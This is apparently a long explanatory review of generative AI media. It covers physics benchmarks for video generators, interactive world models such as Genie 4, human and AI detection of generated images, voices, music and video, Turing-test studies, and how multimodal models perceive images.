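The gap between the commercial and open models is far too large to be luck, but the gap between the top two might be luck. The percentages imply that Seedance 2.5 passed on 113 captions and Veo 3.1 on 97. They also imply that only 20 captions test acoustics, so Veo 3.1's 15% in that category represents three clips, yet the category makes up a fifth of the average.

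Across all ten models, 25.0% of clips never showed the event and about 52% showed it incompletely. Another 5.9% showed it fully but violated physics, and 16.9% passed. Of the clips that showed the whole event, about 74% had acceptable physics. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is showing the event at all.

That conclusion depends partly on how the test classifies failures. Each caption states the result, so if someone turns the switch and the lamp stays dark, the video fails on adherence as well as physics. Some of the failures counted as not following the caption are therefore also failures to show the effect of an action.

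### Gaining physics marks by showing nothing

According to Chen and colleagues, earlier tests rewarded videos in which nothing happens, because they gave every video a physics score. Such videos break few physical laws. If a prompt asks for a ball to knock over a bottle and the model shows a ball resting beside a bottle, a judge asked only about physics has nothing to mark down.

PhyRubric has a third verdict, "not shown", for items about a moment that the clip never shows. If the whole event is missing, the clip gets no physics score, so it can't raise the model's average. Seedance 2.5 left out the event in 5.7% of its clips and Veo 3.1 in 8.6%, while the open models left it out in 20.0% to 44.5%.

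When the researchers scored these clips the older way, every open model's average physics score rose by 0.16 to 0.59 points on the five-point scale. Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B would have ranked second, behind Seedance 2.5 and ahead of Veo 3.1, although its joint score ranks eighth of the ten. A physics score is therefore uninformative unless the same clip also has to show the event, but the finding doesn't mean that models avoid difficult events in order to score well.

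Chen and colleagues regard a missing event as a failure of physical knowledge, because the caption already describes what should happen. This is plausible but hard to establish, since mishandling the verb might also lead a model to generate a static scene.

### Other scoring methods

Five months earlier, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to missing events in *Physics Question Scene Graph*. They turned each of 65 prompts into a graph of yes-or-no questions. For a prompt about a ball dropping onto a pillow, the first questions ask whether the ball and pillow are there, the next whether the ball drops, and the last whether the pillow squashes when the ball lands. A no to one question also counts as a no to every question that depends on it.

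Veo 3 scored 0.98 for objects, 0.78 for actions and 0.68 for physics, and Sora 2 scored 0.95, 0.75 and 0.69. The open model Wan 2.1 scored 0.86, 0.53 and 0.46. A missing object, such as a ball, also lowers the physics score, so 0.68 doesn't mean that Veo 3 broke physics in 32% of the events it showed. Dividing 0.68 by 0.78 gives a very rough estimate that it passed 87% of the physics questions whose actions took place. Like the PhyRubric results, this suggests that leading models often get the physics right when they show the action.

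The estimate may well be too high, because an AI model answered the questions. GPT-5.5, the better of two judges, was right on only 64.6% of physics questions when Pothiraj and colleagues compared its answers with people's on 30 videos. It also tended to answer yes. In one case it described smoke rising from burning paper when the smoke was shooting out sideways.

Other researchers have found similar problems with AI judges. Meng and colleagues found that three judges did no better than chance when asked one general question about whether a video was physically plausible, and that questions about specific events worked better. In PVBench, an AI judge gave full marks 73.7% of the time on physical qualities that the measuring programs could also score. The correlation with people's ratings was only 0.14 for the judge's scores, compared with 0.84 for the programs' measurements.

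People aren't ideal judges either. *PHYPROBE* (2026) cites evidence that viewers notice only glaring violations and that their ratings drift as generators improve. The most reliable results therefore come from measurements or people using a specific checklist.

### A book for a hammer

A model could pass a physics test because it has seen thousands of similar events. Many videos show hammers driving in nails, so a model can learn how such a clip looks without learning that the hammer works because it is hard and heavy. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of learning in *TAILOR*, which pairs each of 80 everyday tasks with five tools: the usual choice, two unusual tools that would work, and two that couldn't. For example, a coin can turn a screw and a hardback book can crack a walnut, but a sponge can't slice a carrot.

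Some prompts describe the result, and others leave the model to work it out. Three people rated each clip using a checklist and two scales from 0 to 5. The table shows their ratings for the prompts that leave the result open.

| Model and measure | Usual tool | Unusual tool that works | Tool that can't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, interaction correct | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| Veo 3.1, physical realism | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
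| Veo 3.1, picture quality | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Sora 2, interaction correct | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Sora 2, physical realism | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Sora 2, picture quality | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The percentages are shares of checklist items, not of perfect clips. In typical failures, a book behaved like a soft object when it hit a nail, and a walnut cracked with no visible force on it. Li and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise familiar interactions instead of reasoning from the properties of objects.

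The fall in correct interactions is strong evidence that familiarity matters. Describing the result in the prompt barely helped, since Veo 3.1 still scored only 45% with unusual tools. The model often can't show a coin turning a screw even when the prompt describes it, so failing to predict what the coin will do is only part of the problem.

But picture quality fell nearly as much as physical realism, so models may simply draw rare combinations badly, whatever the physics. Researchers could test this by requesting clips of the same odd pairs with no interaction, such as a coin lying next to a screw. If those clips looked as good as clips of a screwdriver next to a screw, rarity alone couldn't explain the drop.

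### Worlds that respond to the user

An ordinary video generator completes a clip before anyone watches it. An interactive world model has to continue the scene without knowing what the user will do next. It works in a loop:

1. The model starts from a picture or a written description.
2. The user presses a key, drags something or types an instruction, and the program encodes this as numbers.
3. The network predicts the next frame from the recent frames and the user's action.
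4. The program displays that frame, adds it to the history and returns to step 2.

A conventional video game stores the position of every object and calculates each movement from rules that programmers wrote. A generated world has no game engine running in the background, as Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains. If the user bumps into a ball, it rolls because the network predicts frames in which it rolls. A tower behind the user has no stored position, so whether it is still there when the user turns round depends on what the model retains from earlier frames. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that Genie 3 produced 24 frames a second and drew on up to a minute of earlier detail.

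Small errors add up quickly in such a loop. At 24 frames a second, two minutes of video is 2,880 frames. If an object had a 99.9% chance of staying intact in each frame, independently of the others, it would have only about a 6% chance of staying intact throughout. Raising that to 95% would require an error rate of about one in 56,000 frames.

Google released Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, starting with some of its paying subscribers. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes a user typing instructions that made a mouse grow wings, fly and land on a coffee cup. The scene stayed coherent while the user steered the mouse with the keyboard. Genie 4 also produces speech, music and background noise, and a Google DeepMind engineer told an interviewer that a single model predicts sound and picture together.

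Genie 4 keeps a scene coherent for up to two minutes, which 虎嗅网 describes as twice the limit of Genie 3's trial version. Its memory isn't necessarily twice as good. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* had already described the older model as consistent "for minutes", so the doubling may partly reflect how long Google lets people play. Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026).

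Google's Gemini models can plan the events that Genie 4 generates. If a stove catches fire, a Gemini model can plan for smoke, then sprinklers, then people reacting, and Genie 4 draws each stage. קאהאן (2026), in *כמו במטריקס, רק באמת*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that Google used the two together to train a humanoid robot to play draughts in a virtual room. Training a robot requires more accurate physics than entertainment does, because a robot that practises with the wrong friction could learn the wrong movement, while a player may not mind if a piece slides slightly too far.

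Runway, an American video company, has applied the same loop to software. Its *Introducing Solaris* (31 August 2026) presents a model that draws an app or website frame by frame, with no underlying interface code. Solaris uses each mouse movement as another input for predicting the next frame. A user can drag ingredients into a bowl to order a salad, or ask for a sofa in another colour.

One difficulty is speed, because Runway estimates that an interface stops feeling interactive after a delay of about half a second. Another is keeping words, layout and objects the same through a whole session, since a change between frames that nobody would mind in the shape of a cloud is unacceptable in a price.

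As an example of how open-ended Solaris is, Runway also shows an X-ray of a hand responding to the same drag in two entirely different ways. A designer may want that freedom, but it would be a fault in a simulator unless something else in the scene or instructions explained the difference.

### Learning physics or imitating it

One interpretation is that these systems are learning physics, but imperfectly. Leading models get many events right from newly written captions, and the best commercial model passes PhyRubric about three times as often as the best open one. Even with unusual tools, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 satisfied nearly half of the interaction checklist, which may be more than they could by reproducing common scenes. People's sense of physics is imperfect too, so errors alone don't show that a model has learned no physics.

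On the other reading, the systems imitate how physical events usually look. The kinds of error in PhyRubric seem to support this. About 42% of the violations broke the most basic principles, for example when an object vanished or passed through another, and only 8% concerned finer properties of objects. Infants learn these things in roughly the opposite order, starting with the idea that objects persist. Of the clips with a physics score, 52.9% had no violation, 40.8% had a fatal or central one, and few fell in between, whereas a system that had learned slightly wrong laws should often make small errors.

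PhyRubric's checklists cover the direction and order of changes but not their speed or size, so a ball that falls 20% too slowly passes. The share of basic errors also depends on how many items of each kind the checklists contain. PVBench does measure quantities, and its low scores for forces and energy show that the models get many of them wrong, but they don't explain why.

A third possibility is that a generator has learned more physics than it can apply in one pass. O'Mahony and colleagues tested this by having a Gemini model plan the event first. The planner worked out in words what should happen and used an image editor to draw a few key moments, then Wan2.2 filled in the motion between them. They scored the results on Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark that compares a generated clip with two real films of the same set-up and has a maximum score of 100. Planning raised the larger Wan2.2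 model's score from 32.2 to 55.0.

The smaller Wan2.2 model scored 27.7 when given only the first frame of the real film and 67.4 when given six frames. Some of that gain is automatic, because the supplied frames are already correct, but Wan2.2 evidently draws much of the motion well once it is given where the objects should end up. It still made some balls roll along curved paths between the supplied frames, which suggests that planning isn't the whole problem.

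A decisive test would have to separate how familiar a scene is from how difficult its physics is. Researchers could train a generator on videos with a known range of heights, speeds and materials, then measure its predictions outside that range. These should stay close to the correct values if the generator has learned a physical law, but drift towards the nearest training examples if it is imitating them.

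Interactive models make such experiments easier, because the user can choose what to drop and from where. Without air resistance, the time an object takes to fall from height h is

t = √(2h ÷ g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so an object dropped from four times the height takes twice as long to land. If a world model reproduced that relation for objects and heights absent from its training films, imitation would be a poor explanation. Genie 4 would have to take the test without Gemini's help, because a language model can look up the formula.

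## Whether people can tell generated media from real

Viewers tend to notice only glaring physical errors, so a clip can fail a physics test and still pass for real footage. To measure whether people are fooled, researchers show them a mix of real and generated items and ask which is which. If half the items are real, guessing will be right 50% of the time. When viewers can do no better than guessing, the generated media are indistinguishable from real media for those viewers and those items.

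### Why accuracy alone misleads

A viewer's score depends on how well they can tell generated media from real and on how readily they answer "AI". Someone who calls everything AI would score 100% in a study that counted only the fakes, even though they can't tell the two apart.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use for such judgements, separates the two. The hit rate is the share of generated items that people call AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that they call AI. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is then

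d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell the items apart, however suspicious or trusting they are. For someone who leans towards neither answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, provide figures for a worked example. They showed 136 people without forensic training the kinds of photograph that turn up in small legal disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. Leaving out the 5% of answers that were "unsure", participants called 65.4% of the generated pictures AI, but also 35.8% of the real ones:

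d′ = z(65.4%) − z(35.8%) = 0.40 − (−0.36) = 0.76

The false-alarm rate also matters when interpreting results for individual generators. For example, people could tell pictures by Google's Nano Banana Pro from real photographs, but only slightly better than chance. They labelled 48.5% of its pictures as AI, which Tan and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from chance, but they labelled only 35.8% of real photographs as AI. This gives a d′ of about 0.33, equivalent to 56% accuracy for a viewer with no bias toward either answer.

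### Two image studies, 54% and 85%

Two studies of still images seem to contradict each other. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures of men and women as real or AI-generated, in sessions of 20 drawn from a set of 120, and were right 53.8% of the time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 adults judged 20 portraits each and scored 85.2% on average.

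The two studies used different methods to produce their test images. To get hard cases, Pavão ran captions from real web photographs through Midjourney v7 several times each and kept the most realistic results. Kim and Kim gave each of two generators a real portrait, asked it to write a prompt that would recreate the picture, and used that prompt to make the test image. Their participants also saw four practice portraits with the correct answers, which may have taught them what to look for.

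The generator matters at least as much. On phones, Kim and Kim's participants identified 88.3% of the portraits from Google's Imagen 3 but 79.9% of those from GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the same 200 prompts to six generators and using one picture per prompt, without picking the best. Detection ranged from 48.5% for Nano Banana Pro to 93.0% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus. Depending on which generator a researcher chooses, people may appear to spot nearly all generated photographs or only about half.

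Differences between participants explain less, although age has a large effect. According to a reanalysis in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people in their 20s averaged 88.5% in the portrait study and people in their 60s averaged 65.9%. About 78% of the participants were under 40, but the average would still be about 79% if all five age groups counted equally, and even the oldest group did better than Pavão's volunteers. Pavão recruited through personal and professional networks and thought his participants probably knew more about AI than most people, which should have raised their scores.

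The table shows the two rates for each study, with d′ worked out from the published averages. The split for the portrait study comes from the reanalysis.

| Study and generator | Generated images called AI | Real images called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão, Midjourney v7 (best results only) | 51.8% | 44.2% | 0.19 |
| Tan and colleagues, Nano Banana Pro | 48.5% | 35.8% | 0.33 |
| Tan and colleagues, all six generators | 65.4% | 35.8% | 0.76 |
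| Tan and colleagues, Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 35.8% | 1.84 |
| Kim and Kim, GPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.09 |

Pavão's title slightly overstates his result. His average is nearly four standard errors above 50%, so people could tell the images apart slightly better than chance. The share of people who judged an image correctly ranged from 26% to 87% across images, so some images fooled most people.

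It isn't clear whether looking longer helps. Pavão found that slower answers were more often right, but Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 72.0% among the fastest fifth of answers to 60.6% among the slowest fifth, probably because people spend longest on the pictures they can't work out.

All these generators are at least a year old. The portraits date from July 2025, Midjourney v7 from April 2025 and Nano Banana Pro from November 2025. Newer generated images have tended to be harder to identify. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an Epoch AI analysis, Das reports that American adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

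### Vision models as judges

By July 2026, the best AI models were better than young adults at spotting generated portraits, at least in Kim and Kim's set. Kim and colleagues gave 19 models that accept images and text the same task as the human participants, including the four labelled practice portraits. The best of the 14 models tested in June only matched people in their 20s and 30s, but two of the five models released about four weeks later did better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their 20s. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% with the original practice portraits, but averaged 91.9% over five runs with different ones.

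Those single-run scores hide which model saw the difference more clearly. Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.41 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 3.13, while young adults had about 2.4. Fable 5 caught all 132 generated portraits but called 22.7% of the real photographs AI, which cost it more points than GPT-5.6 Sol lost by missing some fakes. A second quantity from signal detection theory, the criterion c, measures this leaning:

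c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means a leaning towards "AI", a positive c means a leaning towards "real", and 0 means no leaning. People of every age were close to 0, while Fable 5 was at −0.97 and GPT-5.6 Sol at +0.44. With the same sensitivity and no leaning, Fable 5 would have scored about 96%.

The tendency to label real portraits as generated matters more outside the laboratory, where generated portraits may be rare. If ten of 1,000 portraits were generated, a model with Fable 5's error rates would flag all ten, along with about 225 real ones.

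The paper's title adds that the models haven't matched people's "calibration", meaning the balance between "real" and "AI" answers rather than how well they judge their own certainty. Many of the June models also overstated their certainty, by as much as 29 percentage points, but the two leaders didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Fable 5's was 5.7 points too low. Inconsistency was a more serious weakness. When Kim and colleagues changed the practice portraits, the 19 models changed their answers at least once on about a quarter of the images, although some of this was random variation between runs.

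The result may not carry over to newer generators or other subjects. The portraits had been online since August 2025 in files that revealed which were real, so newer models could have been trained on the answers. Tan and colleagues tested four slightly older models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on their evidence photographs. None labeled any real photograph as AI-generated, but on average they detected only 5.9% of Nano Banana Pro's pictures, whereas people detected 48.5%.

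### Voices

A voice clone is a synthetic imitation of a particular person's voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) tested whether clones sound like the person they imitate and whether they sound human. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

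The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the 80% figure as evidence of a greater risk of impersonation. That is reasonable for a phone call in which the victim has no reason to be suspicious and is only judging who is speaking. But a listener can recognise a friend's voice and still find it robotic, so the figure doesn't mean that clones pass as human 80% of the time. It should also be compared with how often listeners match two genuine recordings of the same person.

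Barrington and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people distinguished real from cloned voices with 70% to 80% accuracy. Cloning seems to have improved since then, though the studies used different recordings and methods. The clones in the 2024 paper are at least two years old, and a current system may well produce more convincing ones.

### Conversation and the Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine could show intelligence by holding a typed conversation that a judge couldn't tell from a person's. He predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes (Gajewska, 2025, *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*). Many later writers set a stricter threshold of 50%.

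Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had judges talk to one partner at a time for five minutes, rather than compare two, and then decide whether that partner was human. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time, so they could tell the difference to some extent (d′ is about 0.34), even though 54% on its own looks like chance. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed as human 22% of the time.

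In the harder form of the Turing test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and has to pick the human. A generally trusting judge gives the machine no advantage, because choosing the machine means rejecting a real person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested four systems this way, again for five minutes.

| System | Year of origin | Instructed to adopt a humanlike persona | Chosen as the human |
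|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 2024 | Yes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 1966 | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | No | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's standard and by the stricter one. Judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, but if they couldn't tell it from a person, the figure would be about 50%. The judges were responding to some real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but they mistook it for a sign of humanity. A judge who reversed that preference would have been right 73% of the time. LLaMa-3.1's 56% didn't differ significantly from 50%, so "indistinguishable" describes that model better.

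GPT-4o's 21% also conflicts with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes another experiment in which participants took GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. Whether a model passes evidently depends heavily on its instructions and the form of the test. By default, chatbots write like helpful assistants and may say that they are AI, so a test without a persona partly measures whether the model imitates a person without being told to. GPT-4o is now two and a half years old and GPT-4.5 nearly two, and OpenAI has since replaced them with several generations of models.

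### Music

The most quoted result on music is that 97% of people can't tell AI songs from human ones. It comes from a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that the music streaming company Deezer (2025) commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos. Participants heard three tracks, two of them generated, and judged whether each was entirely AI-made, a test that Deezer says 97% "failed".

If failing means getting at least one of the three tracks wrong, random guessers would have failed 87.5% of the time. The listeners did worse, which suggests that at least one track misled nearly everyone. Three tracks are far too few to represent generated music, and Deezer doesn't name the generator. Deezer also promotes its own detection tool, so it benefits from an alarming figure. The test took place in October 2025.

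Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *Echoes of Humanity*, using songs that users of the music generator Suno had posted between July 2023 and February 2025. Each of 308 listeners heard four pairs of songs, with one generated song per pair. Some pairs combined songs at random, and others matched songs that sounded alike. When listeners named one song as the AI's, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs, no better than guessing, and 66% of the time on similar pairs. For similar pairs with lyrics, the figure was 75%.

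Similar songs are easier to tell apart, probably because when style and tempo match, listeners can concentrate on the remaining differences, especially in the voice, which many participants mentioned. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music.

These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both or neither of the songs were generated, or that they couldn't decide. The random pairs also used only five generated songs, so the chance-level result is weaker evidence than the number of listeners suggests. The newest song is almost two years old.

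### Video

In the studies so far, people are only slightly better at telling real from generated video than they are with the hardest images. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 short clips each in November 2025. Half were real, and the rest came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The clips showed everyday scenes on health, environmental and entertainment topics, and the researchers had screened the generated ones for realism. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with an average sensitivity (d′) of 0.66 and almost no bias towards answering "real" or "generated".

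In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 clips and compared three ways of making a video. People caught 79% of the clips in which LTX Video animated a still image, 49% of the real clips that Wan VACE had extended beyond the edges of the frame, and 43% of the clips that Veo 3 made from text. Each method used a different model, so the differences may come more from the models than from the methods.

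The third study concerns footage of wars, disasters and other crises. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine generators the first frame of a real video to continue. Reviewers caught 68.6% of the clips from open models and 52.9% of those from closed ones. All five reviewers labelled 633 of the generated clips real. A Gemini model scored only 54.7% at separating these clips from real footage.

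| Study and generator | Generated clips called AI | Real clips called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, LTX Video | 79% | 36% | 1.16 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |
| Liang and colleagues, open models | 68.6% | 28.1% | 1.06 |
| Liang and colleagues, closed models | 52.9% | 28.1% | 0.65 |
| Liang and colleagues, Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 28.1% | 0.34 |

People failed to identify most of the clips from Veo 3 and Seedance 2.0 as AI-generated. But they labeled generated clips as AI more often than they did real ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, as they did with Nano Banana Pro's pictures. The Veo 3 figure is based on only six clips, so another six could give a noticeably different result.

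Xue et al. and Sarfraz et al. both removed the sound, which made the clips comparable but also removed evidence that could have helped viewers spot fakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone, perhaps because each added medium is another chance for an error, like the crunching pasta in the Veo 3 remake of the spaghetti scene. The tests therefore don't show how often people would recognize a Veo 3 or Sora 2 clip as generated if they heard its original soundtrack. Veo 3 is now 19 months old, Sora 2 is 14 months old, and ByteDance has replaced Seedance 2.0 with version 2.5.

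Realistic fakes also make people doubt genuine media. Participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' study judged about half of the real nature clips to be AI-generated, and those in Tan and colleagues' study judged 51.3% of real receipts to be AI-generated. Someone with a genuine receipt may therefore struggle to convince others it is real.

### Does passing as real count as solving the task?

The argument that it does is based on what the product is for. A background shot in a film or a photograph in an advertisement only has to look real to the people who see it. If they can't tell it from something made with a camera, a stricter standard would test something they don't care about. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden applied similar reasoning to art. As Gajewska reports, she proposed that a program passes if people can't distinguish its work from a human's, or see as much aesthetic value in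 it, or both.

A picture meant to deceive only has to pass as real, and doesn't have to be original or beautiful. Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers who sent shops AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. Such a picture only has to convince one employee. The leading image models have met that standard since at least late 2025, without anyone having to select the best of several pictures.

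One objection to these tests is that participants don't know what the image was supposed to show. They judge whether it is real or generated, not whether it matches its prompt or the facts. A realistic image of the wrong building would pass as real, and so would a professional-looking map with every country misnamed if the viewer didn't know the geography.

Passing a test of realism is also weak evidence of control, meaning users' ability to get the particular result they want. Researchers who keep only the most convincing pictures hide the failures, as does any measure that counts only the best of several attempts. Even when nobody selects the pictures, a picture of a cracked cup can pass as real although the crack isn't where the user asked for it.

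Tests of whether people can tell generated media from real also don't measure originality, which is a problem especially in the arts. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) objects that Turing-style listening tests confuse being indistinguishable from human music with being good, and reward imitation over creativity. A program that only played back obscure human recordings would pass every such test, even though it composed nothing.

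Researchers have proposed tests that require more than imitation. Gajewska describes the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it can repeatably produce something whose origin its designer can't explain. This is a poor test of originality for neural networks, since their designers often can't explain a particular output, even a dull one. In a more useful later version by the computer scientist Mark Riedl, a judge picks a type of work and a set of criteria, a referee checks that the request is realistic for an average person, and the machine has to satisfy all the criteria. This tests control as well as creativity, and image models whose output easily passes for photographs still often fail it when there are many criteria.

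The objections make passing as real a separate achievement, but not a lesser one. Whether a picture passes also depends on who is looking. The July 2025 portraits fooled people in their 60s about a third of the time and people in their 20s about a ninth of the time, and they never fooled Claude Fable 5. Viewers can also learn what to look for, so a picture that passes one year may look obviously generated the next.

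## Understanding pictures

Andrej Karpathy's blog post *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012) discusses a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, behind him, presses a foot on the scale. People in the background are smiling. Karpathy listed what a computer would have to work out to understand the picture as a person does:

- There are three mirrors, so some of the people are reflections.
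- The man is standing on a scale, which takes up only a few white pixels, so his pose is the main clue.
- A scale measures force, so Obama's foot will make the reading too high.
- The man can't see Obama's foot and doesn't know about it.
- People worry about their weight, so the reading will confuse him.
- The others are smiling because they expect his confusion, and it is funnier because the culprit is the president.

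Karpathy concluded that the field was "very, very far" from this. He doubted that much more data and a better learning algorithm would be enough, and suspected that computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world. Developers of today's multimodal models have mostly relied on much more data and better learning algorithms.

The photograph is now a poor test of image understanding because explanations of the joke are online. Karpathy's post explains it, and the caption reproduced in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) says that Obama "jokingly" put his toe on the scale, names the man as Marvin Nicholson, and gives the place as a locker room at the University of Texas. A chatbot that explains the joke may have worked through everything on Karpathy's list, or it may have learned the answer from the web. A fairer test would use an unpublished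 photograph of a similar prank, or an altered copy of this one with Obama's foot on the floor. A model that still described a prank in the altered copy would be relying on memory.

### How a model takes in an image

Designs vary, but a typical multimodal model processes a picture in four steps:

1. A program resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares, or patches, of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels.
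2. A network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. The patches exchange information inside the network, so the list for a patch of fur can also record that the fur belongs to a cat.
3. A smaller network converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words, often merging four neighbouring patches into one visual token.
4. The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence, and predicts the answer token by token.

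A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, or 1,024 visual tokens after merging, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose the picture contains a clock with a minute hand 80 pixels long. In one minute, the tip of the hand moves

2π × 80 ÷ 60 ≈ 8.4 pixels

which is about a quarter of the width of a token. The numbers in a token can record where the hand lies within that square, but the encoder learns to keep this detail only if its training rewards it. Encoders that learned by matching pictures to captions, as CLIP did, had little reason to, since captions rarely give the exact angle of anything.

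The number of objects can get lost in a similar way. One egg in a tray may spread over several tokens, and one token may cover parts of two eggs, so the model can't count eggs by counting tokens. Where two ropes cross, one token may contain pieces of both, and the model has to work out where each rope continues.

People solve such problems by looking again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with current models, which appear to encode an image once, as a fixed set of tokens. A model can attend to different tokens as it reasons, but it can't recover a detail that none of them contains.

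### Naming objects and judging shapes

In mid-2025, general-purpose models were much better at identifying what was in a picture than at judging its geometry. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, compared them with specialist vision systems, each built for a narrow task. The specialist systems produce outlines and depth maps, but most chatbots produce only text, so the researchers broke each task into questions with short answers. To locate a sheep, for example, their program divided the picture into nine parts, asked the model which contained any of the sheep, discarded the rest and repeated the process.

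The table compares GPT-4o with a specialist limited to the same coarse steps. The last column, calculated from the published scores, places GPT-4o on a scale where 0% is the score for a blank image and 100% is the specialist's score.

| Task and measure | Blank image | GPT-4o | Specialist | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects (average precision) | under 0.01 | 60.6 | 90.1 | 67% |
| Naming what each region shows (overlap with the correct answer) | 0.03 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 74% |
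| Saying which of two regions is nearer (% correct) | 54.2 | 70.6 | 93.7 | 41% |
| Judging how far surfaces face left or right (correlation) | −0.48 | −0.14 | 0.64 | 30% |

Results depended heavily on the prompting method. When Ramachandran and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for an object's coordinates, it scored 17.7 for locating objects instead of 60.6. Models also named regions more accurately when given enlarged crops instead of one picture with the regions outlined, which fits the idea that they have "blurry vision". Some errors came from a bias towards judging higher points as farther away, which models showed even on a blank image. Higher points are often farther away outdoors, but not on a ceiling.

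Ramachandran and colleagues expected models that can produce images to close the gap once developers trained them directly on such tasks. In April 2026, Google did much of this by giving Nano Banana Pro a small amount of extra training in drawing its answers, for instance by colouring each pixel according to its distance. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, Vision Banana. Averaged over four datasets, it scored 0.929 for estimating distances, against 0.918 for the specialist model Depth Anything 3. Its average error in judging which way surfaces face was 18.9 degrees, against 19.6 for the specialist Lotus-2. It was still about as good as Nano Banana Pro at making pictures.

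These margins are small, and the comparisons exclude specialists trained on the same datasets as the tests. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, Vision Banana scored 69.9 for labelling regions, while a specialist trained on Cityscapes scored 84.2. But a second group has since reported a similar result for depth. Cañada and Garabito (2026), in *Iris-Z*, trained one generator to produce pictures together with their depth. It had no layers designed for geometry, but at sufficient scale it outperformed the leading specialists on established depth tests.

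Image generators do much worse at geometry without that training. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested ordinary commercial generators with only a written instruction. On indoor photographs, Nano Banana 2's depth estimates were off by 12.8% on average, compared with 4.5% for the specialist Depth Anything V2. No generator could reliably show which way surfaces faced, although some produced maps that looked convincing.

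The same generators were better at finding things from a description, especially in unusual pictures. When asked to mark an object in manga drawings, Nano Banana 2 scored 55.4 for overlap with the correct area, while the best specialist scored 18.0. The weakness in geometry that the EPFL study found therefore came partly from a lack of training in the task. But these models draw their answers, so the results don't show that a chatbot can now describe distances accurately in words.

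### Tasks that people find easy

Stanford HAI reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 88.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with diagrams and charts, compared with 88.6% for the best human expert. But models do surprisingly badly on some visual tasks that need no expert knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% on MMMU but read only 8.9% of clocks correctly on ClockBench.

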